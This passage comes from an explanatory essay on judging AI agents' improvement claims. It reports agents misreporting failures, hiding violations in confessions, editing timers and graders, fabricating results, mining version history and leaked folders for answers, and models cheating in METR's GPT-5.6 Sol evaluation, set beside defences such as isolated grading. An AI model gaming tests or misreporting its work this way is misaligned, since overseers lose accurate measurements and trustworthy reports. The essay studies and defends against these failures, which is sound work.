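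These rates are low, but they are shares of all sessions, including those in which the agent had nothing to hide. If an agent fails in 10 sessions out of 100 and reports success in two of those ten, it hides a fifth of its failures, but only about 2% of its success messages are false. If the same agent fails half the time on harder work and still hides a fifth of its failures, one success message in six is false. A rate measured in everyday use is therefore a poor guide to how far an evaluator can trust the agent on difficult tasks.

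The judge can also miss overselling. Zhang tuned the rubric to avoid false alarms about severe cases, and a judge that reads only the session can't detect a false claim that the session doesn't contradict. Still, an agent that lost nothing by overselling would do it whenever it failed. Unless failures were very rare in these sessions, current agents seem to have something like a cost of lying.

### When good writing stops being evidence

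Readers also take details such as exact timings, a list of changed files and a few frank caveats as a sign that the writer did the work. This was a reasonable inference about human writers, who had to spend time on them. Job applications show that the inference is weaker when a language model can supply the details.

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies 2.7 million applications for small coding jobs on Freelancer.com, submitted before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Each applicant names a price and writes a short proposal. Galdin and Silbert used a language model to score how closely each proposal was tailored to the job, and click records to estimate how long the applicant had spent on it.

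Before ChatGPT, tailoring was a useful signal because better-tailored proposals tended to take more effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would complete the job. Raising a proposal's tailoring score by one standard deviation improved the applicant's chances of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $26, on jobs where bids ran from $30 to $250. After ChatGPT, employers' willingness to pay for tailored proposals fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted whether a hired worker would finish. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones had taken less effort.

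Other things changed over the same period, so Galdin and Silbert also built a model of the market from the earlier data and removed the written signal from it. In that simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. These figures estimate the effect of losing the signal completely and are not observed changes.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) also finds that AI writing made cover letters a weaker signal on Freelancer, and that employers began to give them less weight within six months. It finds no evidence that overall matching rates or wages changed. That doesn't rule out the harm in Galdin and Silbert's simulation, where the hiring rate fell by only 1.5% and the larger change was in who got the jobs. A signal may also weaken unevenly. In *Labor market signals* (2026), language models improved weaker applicants' letters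 the most, but mainly in standard passages that mattered little to recruiters, so the applicants received no more interview invitations.

A written signal can still be informative after AI makes writing easier. Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2025) point out in *Undermining Mental Proof* that if AI halves the effort for both strong and weak senders, some difference between them remains. In Spence's example, the employer could restore the old separation by doubling the requirement. The signal fails when AI lets weak senders produce it with as little effort as strong ones. Weak agents can already write reports as easily as strong agents can, so an evaluator who gives credit for thorough write-ups is rewarding something every agent can supply.

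### A conference asks its authors to explain themselves

The organisers of the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, face a similar problem with research papers. In *Explaining the New Policies*, the STOC 2027 committee writes that people can now use AI to make progress on important problems without understanding them or the field. The committee wanted to protect reviewers from a flood of papers and the audience from speakers who couldn't answer basic questions.

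STOC's *Call for Papers* limits each author to five submissions. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names. Authors may use AI but must disclose substantial use, and they must record a 20- to 30-minute talk about each paper. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require a listed author to give the talk in person and appear on screen. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone, and a paper without a video counts as withdrawn.

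The video is much harder for some authors to make than for others. Someone who understands the proof can explain it in an afternoon, while someone who doesn't must first learn it or risk an embarrassing recording. Under the limit of five, every author gives up the same thing to submit a paper, one place, but that place is worth more for a strong paper than for a weak one, so authors have a reason to hold back their weaker work.

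Neither rule is hard to get around. An author can rehearse a script that an AI system wrote, and reviewers can't interrupt a recording. Wojtowicz and DeDeo cite an observation from cryptography that a non-interactive proof is harder to write because it has to answer every possible question in advance. A live interview would be a stricter test but would take reviewers far more time. Submissions also rose despite the rules, from about 800 in each of the previous two years to 1,665 on the public STOC list. The committee had thought 1,200 to 1,600 likely. There might have been many more submissions without the limit.

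The video is evidence that an author understands the paper. Checking whether the theorem is true still requires the written proof, which the rules require in full. An evaluator can't use a video the same way for AI agents, because a language model can explain work it never did as fluently as work it did. Limiting the number of claims and naming a person who answers for them would be easier to apply to AI agents, because these rules affect the people who run the agent.

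### Rewarding an admission separately

Another approach changes what the agent gains from its account. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a model to write a confession after its main answer. In the confession, the model lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts. During training, a separate model scores the confession only for honesty. That score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so a model that admits to cheating on a test keeps any reward it got by cheating and receives more for admitting it.

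In Crawford and Sobel's terms, the method is meant to reduce the bias to zero for the confession alone, because a model that gains nothing from looking good in its confession has no incentive to distort it.

OpenAI gives the example of a model asked to write a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model didn't count reliably, but it wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, which could mislead a careless grader. It then said in its confession that it had not met the requirement.

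OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4% of all cases. As with the coding sessions, the share of violations that went unreported must be higher, because not every case involved a violation. If the model had misbehaved in half of the cases, it would have left nearly 9% of its violations unreported. OpenAI attributes almost all of the misses to real confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't noticed its mistake.

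In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately graded both the main answers and the confessions with a weak judge that the model could fool. The main answers got worse while the judge rated them more highly, but the confessions became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly all of its violations. OpenAI's explanation is that a truthful account backed by evidence is easier to produce than an invented one consistent enough to pass the judge. If that is right, the confession has its own differential trade-off, because lying is harder than telling the truth. OpenAI calls this a key assumption, and it may not hold for a more capable model, which could find a consistent false story easy to write.

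OpenAI trained the model only on a small scale and presents the results as a proof of concept. Confessions reveal bad behaviour without preventing it, and they can't reveal a mistake that the model doesn't know it made. An admission is therefore much stronger evidence than a clean report. An evaluator can throw out a speedup if the agent admits that it edited the timer, but still has to measure the speedup if the agent reports that it followed every instruction.

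The separation of rewards also applies only to training. If a developer compares several models and releases the one that confesses least, it may be selecting for concealment as well as for good behaviour. An evaluator who rejects every result that comes with an admission creates the same pressure, because an agent that hides its shortcut has a chance of passing. To keep agents admitting their shortcuts, the evaluator would have to treat a confessed shortcut more leniently than one that an audit uncovers.

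## Results that cannot be produced without the ability

An evaluator would not need the agent's own account of its improvement if the agent produced a result it could not have produced without the ability being tested. Biologists call this kind of evidence an index signal, and their standard example is the roar of a red deer stag.

The stag's throat and mouth form a tube that resonates at several frequencies, called formants. In a plain tube closed at one end, the gap between neighbouring formants is

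$$\Delta f = \frac{c}{2L}$$

Here *c* is the speed of sound, about 350 metres per second in warm breath, and *L* is the length of the tube. The gap is 350 hertz for a 50-centimetre tube and 250 hertz for a 70-centimetre tube. Large stags have longer tubes, so a rival can hear how big they are, and a small stag can't grow a longer neck to sound bigger.

The biologists John Maynard Smith and David Harper used the word "index" for signals like this, which a physical constraint keeps honest. For an index, the cost to a low-quality sender in Hurd's condition is effectively infinite. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 10 Summary*, from a textbook on animal communication, also describes indices that depend on what the sender knows. For example, someone who opens a safe in front of witnesses has shown that they know the combination. An AI agent has no body to limit it, so an evaluator has to look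 for limits on what it knows or can compute.

### Unable, or better off not trying

Számadó and colleagues doubt that biologists have found any clear cases of signals that animals are unable to fake. They write that the supposed constraints remain untested, and that it is very hard to find out whether an animal is unable to fake a signal or would just lose more than it gained. Stags lengthen their vocal tract as they roar by pulling the larynx down towards the breastbone. A small stag might be able to pull it further but refrain because the effort would harm it too much in other ways. The roar would then depend on a trade-off, like the peacock's tail.

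They also object that the constraint itself needs explaining. If small stags can't roar like large ones, a biologist still has to explain why evolution hasn't produced small stags that can. Jay Biernaskie and colleagues reply that an index describes the mechanism that keeps a signal honest in living animals, and that how the mechanism evolved is a separate question. Számadó and colleagues accept the distinction but expect the evolutionary explanation to involve trade-offs.

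If an agent could fake a test but doesn't find it worthwhile, a large enough reward will change that. Only a test that the agent has no means of faking keeps working at any reward. Evaluators should therefore be slow to call a test impossible to fake, because the label encourages people to attach large rewards to the test.

The origin of the constraint is easier to explain here, since the evaluator built it or took it from mathematics. It is harder to judge whether the constraint will last, because a calculation that this year's agents and hardware cannot do may be routine in two years.

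### Why a number is easier to borrow than a roar

An agent can copy a result from a file, whereas a stag can't copy a larger stag's roar. So even if a computational index is hard to produce without the ability and easy to check, the evaluator also has to know that this agent produced it during the test, and how much help it had.

Factoring, which means finding the prime numbers that multiply to give a larger number, is a good example. One approach is to look for two squares whose difference is a multiple of the number. For 91, the squares of 10 and 3 will do:

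$$10^2 - 3^2 = (10-3)(10+3) = 7 \times 13 = 91$$

Factoring a number by finding suitable squares gets very hard as the number grows, but checking the answer by multiplying the factors stays easy. An evaluator can therefore choose two large primes at random, multiply them and give the agent only the product. Nobody has published the answer, because the evaluator has just generated the number. If the agent works on an isolated machine with fixed computing resources, and the evaluator records which software it started with, a correct answer is strong evidence that this agent can factor numbers of that size with those resources and that software.

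If the agent picks the number, it can choose two primes first and multiply them, which takes a fraction of a second. If the evaluator leaves the answer in the computer's memory, the agent may read it, as o3 did in METR's kernel task.

The test is also narrow, because it shows only skill at factoring, and few people want an agent for that. Many improvements that a company cares about, such as clearer code or better judgement, have no known equivalent test.

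### Two primes of 135 digits

In September 2026, Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, published a result of this kind in *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026). He gave two 135-digit primes and stated that he had "factored with Claude" the 896-bit number in the title. RSA-896 is one of the challenge numbers that the security company RSA published to test how hard factoring is. RSA encryption keys are usually much longer, at 2,048 bits.

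Anyone can check Weis's result by multiplying the two primes, which takes an ordinary computer far less than a second. According to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026), Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to run on graphics processors (GPUs), and the job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, or nearly a billion seconds of computing on one GPU.

The multiplication proves that somebody found the factors, but it doesn't show how much of the credit belongs to Claude, Weis, the software or the hardware. *Claudeが2048台のGPUで因数分解したRSA-896の話* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of a longer account by Weis, identifies the software as CADO-NFS, an existing program for the standard method of factoring very large numbers. Claude converted it to run on GPUs and managed the job on up to 2,048 of them while they were otherwise idle. The job took thirty GPU-years of computation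 in ten days, an average of about 1,100 GPUs. Weis didn't claim to have made the method meaningfully faster, and *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a site that tracks factoring records, calls the year's records "faster engineering, not a math break".

If Claude's code had been half as fast, the job would have needed 60 GPU-years and ended with the same two primes. The primes therefore show what the whole combination could do, but almost nothing about how good Claude's code was. To measure that, somebody would have to run Claude's version and the best earlier one on the same number and compare how much compute each used. That comparison again depends on a baseline, which can be distorted in all the same ways.

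The previous record, set earlier that month, shows that a correct answer can reveal little about how it was produced. Eric Lu, an engineer at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, posted a 130-digit number that divides the 260-digit challenge number RSA-260. Hall explained in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* that a single division confirms the claim. Hall reported that Lu had apparently used no AI, but noted that a post from Devin's account conflicted with this. Lu credited "good old paper and pencil", perhaps as a joke. In a later report, *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, kjfriedo credited GPUs and AI agents.

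Lu's prime divides the number exactly, no matter how Lu found it. Hall guessed that Lu had tried primes at random until one divided evenly, but that can't be right, because there are about 3 × 10¹²⁷ primes of that length.

### What a proof checker guarantees

Mathematical proofs can also be hard to find and easy to check, if a computer does the checking. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs in enough detail that a program can verify every step. Its small kernel accepts a proof only if each step follows from the rules of logic, the stated axioms or something the kernel has already accepted. The evaluator doesn't need to follow the argument, trust the agent or know whether it reasoned brilliantly or tried a million variations.

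Agents now produce computer-checked proofs on a very large scale. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how dozens of agents under one researcher wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, 2026) announces the first such proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a result in algebra whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Dozens of agents directed by Axiom Math's staff wrote it in 24 days.

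The kernel guarantees that the proof establishes the formal statement, but somebody still has to check that the statement is the intended one. Suppose an agent speeds up a sorting program and proves that its output is always in order. A program that throws away its input and returns an empty list also satisfies that statement. The agent also has to prove that the output contains the same items as the input.

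A reader can easily check a formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, because it takes one line to state that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. The classification of finite simple groups is much harder to check, because its statement has to define several infinite families of groups and 26 exceptional ones. A mistake in one definition could turn it into a different theorem with a valid proof. Where possible, the evaluator should write the formal statement and leave only the proof to the agent.

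An agent that is stuck can also cheat by declaring the missing step as an axiom, which Lean's kernel accepts without proof. This is easy to catch, because Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three axioms, and the list also shows any step the author marked as unfinished.

A bug in Lean's proof-checking kernel could let a false proof through. Mathematicians would probably hit such a bug only by accident, but training that rewards accepted proofs would reinforce any trick that exploited it. Lean's programming features also give an agent ways to interfere with the process around the kernel. Evaluators can reduce both risks by rechecking the finished proof on a clean machine with a second, independently written checker, so that a fake would have to get past both checkers.

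After these checks, a proof is about the best evidence there is that a theorem is true. As evidence about the agents, it has the same weakness as the two primes. Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor completed the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, so the agents could build on their work. Axiom Math's project also exposed errors in the published proof of the classification, most of them minor, so someone had to repair that proof as well as translate it. The finished proof doesn't show whether the agents or the staff found the repairs.

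### A real pattern with a disputed discoverer

*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics, where checking a candidate solution takes almost no time or money, with biology, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. A dispute from autumn 2026 shows how much harder it is to judge an agent's contribution when tests have these limits.

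Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (23 September 2026) announced a discovery that Claude had made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Biologists first noticed CRISPR, a bacterial defence system they later turned into a gene-editing tool, as an odd series of repeats in bacterial DNA.

Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) describes a search in which about 950 agents worked for 21 hours, gathered more than 200,000 enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and narrowed them to 3,500 candidate systems and then to 20 written reports. In viruses that infect bacteria, the agents found one such enzyme beside a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced repeats. Earlier studies had identified the enzyme. When one of these viruses infected bacteria in Anthropic's laboratory, the repeats produced separate short RNA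 molecules, so they apparently have a function, but nobody knows what it is.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently completed a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that his unpublished work described "essentially the same finding". He had kept drafts and analyses in a private Claude account. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) reports that he wondered whether Anthropic's team had learned from his conversations with Claude. The company denies this. Mestre doesn't allege deliberate copying and says he couldn't prove it. He thinks it more likely that human direction and earlier knowledge played a larger part than the announcement suggested.

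No one disputes that the repeats exist. Other biologists can look for them in the DNA sequences, and if Mestre is right, two groups have now seen them. His account weakens only the claim that Claude was first. Outsiders can't yet settle who was first because they can't compare his unpublished work with Anthropic's.

Mestre could have protected himself with a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from a file. It is practically impossible to find a different file that gives the same string. A researcher who publishes the hash of a draft in March can release the draft in October, and anyone can confirm that it existed in March. The hash reveals nothing about the findings in the meantime, but it also doesn't show who wrote the draft.

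The claim that the agents worked on their own is harder to test. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Anthropic's scientific paper on the work by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, relies on trajectories showing that Claude recognised the repeats by reading the DNA directly. The paper links this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This is good evidence about who noticed the pattern during the run, but weaker evidence about the help that came before, such as the choice of which enzymes to search and what the model had learned in training. The biologist Ilya Finkelstein, quoted by Recul, thinks such systems do "grunt work" very well when experts direct them, and points out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists.

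An evaluator could test the ability more cleanly by inventing a new repeat pattern, hiding it in a few of many thousands of sequences and seeing whether the agents report it without a hint. No training data or private conversation could contain the answer. A success would show that agents can notice such patterns unaided, though not that they did so in September.

### A minimum without a maximum

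When an agent factors a fresh number or proves a new theorem, the evaluator learns that the agent is at least that capable with the help it had. A failure does not set an upper limit on its ability, because the agent may have had poor instructions, too little time or a broken task, or may have held back deliberately. It may also have been unlucky, since an agent that solves a problem in one attempt out of ten will fail five independent attempts in a row 59% of the time.

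Researchers factored RSA-250 in 2020, and nobody factored another challenge number for six years. That gap was a poor measure of what people could have done if they had been willing to pay for the computing. Emmanuel Thomé, a member of the team behind the 2020 record, told Hall that RSA-260 should take only about three times as much computing as RSA-250 and was "certainly feasible".

This is awkward for claims of improvement, because an improvement is a difference between two abilities. Suppose the old agent fails a task and the new one passes. If *d* is the ability that the task requires with the help provided, the pass shows that

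$$a_{\text{new}} \ge d$$

To conclude that the new agent is better, the evaluator also needs to know that

$$a_{\text{old}} < d$$

The old agent's failure doesn't show that the model improved, even when the new agent's answer is impossible to fake. A developer could easily fake improvement by giving the old agent ten minutes and the new one eight hours, then presenting the new agent's genuine, freshly computed answer as proof of progress, even though the model hadn't changed.

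Running times have the same asymmetry. If a program finishes correctly in 50 seconds by an accurate clock, it can run at least that fast on that machine and input. But a slow time for the original program may only reflect poor settings, as it could with GROMACS.

An evaluator who wants to measure improvement has to work as hard to get a good baseline result as the agent did to get the new one. That means giving the old agent the same hours, hardware and tools, and enough attempts that bad luck is unlikely to explain a worse result. This can't prove that the old agent lacked the ability, but it removes the easiest way to make an unchanged agent look better.

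## Scores the agent can tamper with

Most improvements to software or models can't be checked as conclusively as a factorization or a proof, so evaluators usually rely on a benchmark score. The agent often works on the same machine as the files that determine the score.

### From the agent's files to a number

When an agent stops, it leaves files such as a changed program, a trained model or a list of predictions. The grader runs or reads these files and checks the output against tests or reference answers. It then combines measurements such as accuracy or running time into one number.

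The reported score is evidence of real quality only if five conditions are met. The graded files must come from the work the evaluator asked for, and the grader must be the one the evaluator wrote. The agent must not have had the answers. The measurement must track what the evaluator cares about, and the score must include the bad results.

You can't tell from a high score that one of these steps has failed. Li and colleagues saw this when they had an agent write benchmarks for other agents. In one benchmark, files that were supposed to contain neutral evidence revealed the answers. The agents taking the test got nearly perfect scores, just as they would have if the test had been too easy. A language model found the leak when it reviewed the benchmark's files.

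Li and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, also built HackBench, which tests whether a language model can find reward hacking in the record of a long research run. They sorted the hacks into eight categories but don't prescribe a defence for each. The defences below follow from the step that each category of hack attacks.

| Category | What the agent does | Design that raises the cost of faking |
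|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Writes result files without doing the measurement | The grader computes the results itself in a separate environment |
| Grader hijack | Changes the scoring code or software it depends on | Read-only tests, restored from a clean copy before grading |
| Label leakage | Uses the test answers in training or prediction | No route from the agent's machine to the answers |
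| Omission | Leaves bad results out of the total | The grader chooses the runs and counts all of them |
| Synthetic substitution | Swaps the required data, model or evaluation for an easier one | The grader supplies the data and checks which model it received |
| Skipping the work | Submits a trivial or recycled result | New tasks, with no old solutions within reach |
| Overfitting | Exploits known features of the test data | Test data whose features the agent can't predict |
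| Measurement exploit | Raises the measured quantity without improving what it stands for | Timing outside the agent's process, with a check on the output |

HackBench can't show how common each category is, because Li and colleagues used a language model to insert hacks into 128 of the 169 runs. They had found too few natural hacks, and too few kinds of them.

Some of the categories have caused trouble on public leaderboards, though. Li and colleagues cite PostTrainBench, which gives agents a raw language model to train. Its organisers had to re-audit their results after some agents submitted a ready-made model that could already follow instructions.

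Other cases are harder to classify. In a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, METR saw agents stop training as soon as they reached the target. This followed the rule as written, but METR needed the contest's human maintainer to separate such brittle gains from legitimate ones.

### Closing the easy routes

The evaluator can grade in a separate environment by copying the agent's submission to a clean machine and testing it there, leaving behind anything else the agent changed. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this arrangement for training a coding model. A second model also examined every submission that passed, and those it classed as successful hacks earned no reward. A clean machine is little use if the grader only reads a results file that the agent wrote, so the evaluator has to copy the program or model and measure it again.

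Read-only tests protect against an agent that edits the grader, but an agent with enough control over its machine may be able to remove the restriction. *Maco-RL* (2026) therefore isolated the protected test files and restored them, so the agent's edits couldn't affect the final score.

A timer is safest on a machine the agent can't reach. In METR's kernel task, o3 could interfere with the timer because its code ran in the same process. An external timer would start when the evaluator sends the input and stop when the complete output arrives. The measured time would include data transfer, so the job has to be long enough for that delay not to matter.

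A speed score can be misleading even when the timing is accurate. In one HackBench example, an agent had to make a language model produce text faster. The agent made the system return dummy text whenever the benchmark was running, and measured output rose from 844 to 1,238 tokens (pieces of words) per second. A separate correctness test on other requests would have missed this, so the evaluator has to check the same output that it times.

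The answers are often the hardest thing to keep from an agent. Many coding tasks come from real projects where a programmer has already fixed the bug. A project's version history records every change, so a copy that includes the full history also contains the fix. According to *Maco-RL*, models found such fixes in the history or copied working code from leftover versions elsewhere on the machine. They did this both in early training and in tests, including tasks from the widely used benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The developers responded by deleting the later history and the leftover versions.

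These measures mostly leave honest work as easy as before, but they can sometimes hinder it. An agent without internet access can't look up documentation, and one repairing a failed installation may need to inspect system files that a strict evaluator would hide.

Many benchmarks remain easy to cheat on. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports an audit of 1,860 tasks from five collections in which agents work at a command line. The auditors told three language models to pass the tests without solving the tasks, and didn't let them see the grader's code. The models succeeded on 409 tasks, or 22%. A judge model classified which passes were hacks, and people checked the first 49 hackable tasks and found no false alarms.

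That percentage is the share of tasks on which a determined agent can cheat. Agents that nobody has told to cheat may do so less often. The percentage is also a minimum, because a stronger model might find ways to cheat on some of the other 1,451 tasks.

### Agents that search for answers anyway

Removing the answers protects the score but doesn't stop agents from looking for them. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave nine models 20 difficult tasks from three large open-source projects: the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler collection LLVM. Each model tried every task three times. Gui blocked the internet, removed later changes from the version history, and let the agents read the code but not edit it, so they could only propose a fix.

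Nearly every model looked for the answer. Gui distinguishes three levels of severity. The least severe is looking through the project's history for later changes. The next is searching the version-control system's internal storage for deleted changes. The most severe is leaving the project to search the rest of the computer for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests.

In general, more models tried to cheat on harder tasks. None cheated on two of the simplest, correcting an email address in a copyright notice and adding a standard label for an image format. Gui flagged Claude Opus 4.8 only once, for inspecting installed packages during a task about a failed build, and considers that ordinary engineering.

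In one run, GLM-5.3 Flash recalled that the FFmpeg project had already fixed the bug and tried to download the current code. The download failed, so the model searched the local history for later versions and found none. Because both routes were closed, it could pass only by working out a fix itself, which it did by analysing the code.

Gui believes models learned this habit in training environments that leaked the answers. Gui's experiment doesn't test that explanation, but *Maco-RL* makes it plausible, because models there earned rewards by copying leaked fixes.

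The results don't give a typical rate of cheating, because Gui chose tasks hard enough to provoke it and did not test any of OpenAI's GPT models. Some of the behaviour may also be innocent. An engineer might list the installed libraries for good reasons, so Gui had to decide when doing so counted as an attempt to get the answer.

### Answers that come with the scaffold

A model doesn't need to search for an answer that its scaffold already includes. Suppose a developer saves notes from earlier attempts in a file that the scaffold adds to the model's instructions, and the notes contain solutions to benchmark tasks. The score goes up even though the agent is no better at new tasks, and the trajectory shows no suspicious search because the model only followed its instructions. The developer may have done this deliberately or forgotten what was in the file.

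A sealed test machine doesn't help here, because the agent comes with notes that contain the answers. The evaluator has to read everything the scaffold sends to the model, or rerun the agent without the notes and see whether the score falls.

Gui ran every model in the same purpose-built scaffold, which keeps one developer's notes from favouring one model. An evaluator can't do this when the scaffold itself is the claimed improvement, and instead needs tasks written after the developer finished the scaffold.

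### Whether it helps to ask

Instructing an agent not to cheat is easy, but it barely helped in METR's 2025 tests, where o3 still planned a hack in most runs of one task. In 2026, Li and colleagues reported that their agents, which used GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2, rarely hacked when the instructions explicitly prohibited it. But this was only an observation from preliminary experiments, and they give no rate.

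In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) measured the effect on 89 command-line tasks. They added a folder to the agent's machine that contained the reference solution and the tests. Monitoring software recorded every time the agent opened one of those files, so nobody had to infer a hack from the trajectory. Five models attempted the tasks under five sets of instructions. The figures below are the percentages of runs in which the agent opened the files.

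| Model | No warning | General warning | Warning about a leak | Told not to open tests or solutions | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5 | 15.9 | 5.7 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9 | 25.0 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7 | 11.8 | 2.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7 | 17.4 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7 | 59.8 | 52.3 | 7.0 | 16.3 |

For four of the models, a general warning about hacking cut the rate roughly in half, and more specific instructions brought it close to zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the files more often after the general warning. With fewer than 90 runs in each condition, that rise could be chance, but the warning didn't have the effect it had on the others.

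These results help reconcile METR's findings with those of Li and colleagues. GLM-5.2, which both Roth's and Li's teams used, still opened the files in a quarter of runs after a general warning but in only about 4% after a direct ban. An explicit prohibition could therefore have made hacking rare in Li's experiments. METR's result also comes from a single task with an older model, o3. Most newer models seem to respond better to such instructions, although Gemini's results show that an evaluator can't assume this.

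Specific bans are the most effective instructions but the least useful, because an evaluator who knows enough to write "don't read this folder" can delete the folder instead. Evaluators usually don't know which flaw an agent will find, so Roth and colleagues treat the general warning as the realistic case. A specific ban can also leave a loophole. In one run, after GLM-5.2 had run the scripts in the forbidden folder, it reasoned that the ban covered reading them but perhaps not running them.

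Instructions help settle what counts as cheating. In runs without a warning, the only guidance was a notice in the folder that described the files but didn't forbid opening them. In one such run, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, disclosed this in its final report and offered to redo the task without them. Roth and colleagues count that run as a hack, but an engineer who received the report might not object. If the instructions had explicitly banned reading the tests, there would be little dispute that the run was a hack.

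A low cheating rate on one test is also weak evidence of a low rate on another. Roth and colleagues ran four of the models on ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instructions and an agent can pass only by cheating. The models cheated on 78% to 100% of these tasks, but on at most 2% of the tasks in EvilGenie, another test of reward hacking. GLM-5.2 opened the planted files more often than the other three but cheated least on ImpossibleBench.

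### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

An evaluator who catches an agent cheating still has to decide how to score the run. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, the result differed more than twentyfold depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated.

METR summarises an agent's ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the agent should succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR runs the agent six times on each of more than a hundred tasks and fits a curve to the results. One way to write such a curve is

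$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *p* is the chance that the agent succeeds at a task that takes an expert *t* hours, *h* is the time horizon, and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic scaffold. In one task, it used its intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests. In another, it recovered hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

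| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

If evaluators count a cheating run as a success, the score measures whether the agent can get a pass by any means. If they count it as a failure, they treat the agent as unable to do the task, though it may have been able to and taken a shortcut. Excluding cheating runs avoids both problems, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

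The gap can get so wide because the curve is so flat that a modest change in the success rate moves the halfway point a long way. Suppose that *β* is 0.5 and that an agent honestly passes 60% of 16-hour tasks, cheats on 20% and fails the rest. If cheats count as failures, its success rate is 60% and the formula gives a horizon of 36 hours. If those runs are excluded, the rate is 75% and the horizon is 144 hours. If cheats count as successes, the rate is 80% and the horizon is 256 hours.

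METR doesn't consider any of its three figures a robust measurement, and it regards all estimates above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions.

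The 11.3-hour figure isn't a safe minimum either. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious runs, and human reviewers make the final decision. Any cheating this process misses still counts as a success, and even the best model on HackBench missed more than a quarter of the offending commands on average.

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented METR's newer evidence on public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

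To test a claim of improvement, the evaluator should choose the scoring rule before the runs begin and apply it to both the old and new agents, so that a change of rule isn't mistaken for progress. Even under the same rule, the two scores aren't comparable if one agent cheats much more than the other. To find out what each agent could do without cheating, the evaluator has to block the methods they used to cheat and rerun the affected tasks.

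## Hidden tests, repeated attempts and selective reporting

An agent can report a gain that isn't real even if it never tampers with the grader or sees an answer. Every measurement contains some luck, so an agent that makes many attempts and keeps the highest score tends to keep a lucky one.

### The best of a hundred equal candidates

Suppose an agent writes 100 versions of a program, all exactly as good as the original, and measures each of them once. The measurement errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation *s*, so about two-thirds of the scores fall within *s* of the true value. On average, the highest of *N* scores exceeds the truth by

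$$s\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,N\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{N-1}\,dz$$

Here *φ(z)* is the standard normal density and *Φ(z)* is the chance that a single error, in units of *s*, falls below *z*. The expression multiplying *z* is the density of the largest error, because the largest error is at *z* when one of the *N* errors lands there and all the others fall below it.

| Equal candidates, each measured once | Average false lead of the best one |
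|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56*s* |
| 10 | 1.54*s* |
| 27 | 2.00*s* |
| 100 | 2.51*s* |
| 1,000 | 3.24*s* |

On a 400-task test where every version has a true pass rate of 60%, *s* is 2.45 percentage points, so the best-scoring of 100 versions looks about 6 points better than it is. This overestimate is smaller if all the versions take the same 400 tasks and mostly fail the same ones, because chance then raises or lowers their scores together.

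Most searches also find some real improvements. If the candidates' true qualities are normally distributed with standard deviation *q*, the real share of the winner's lead over the average candidate is

$$\frac{q^2}{q^2+s^2}$$

When *q* equals *s*, half of the lead is real. When *q* is a third of *s*, only a tenth is.

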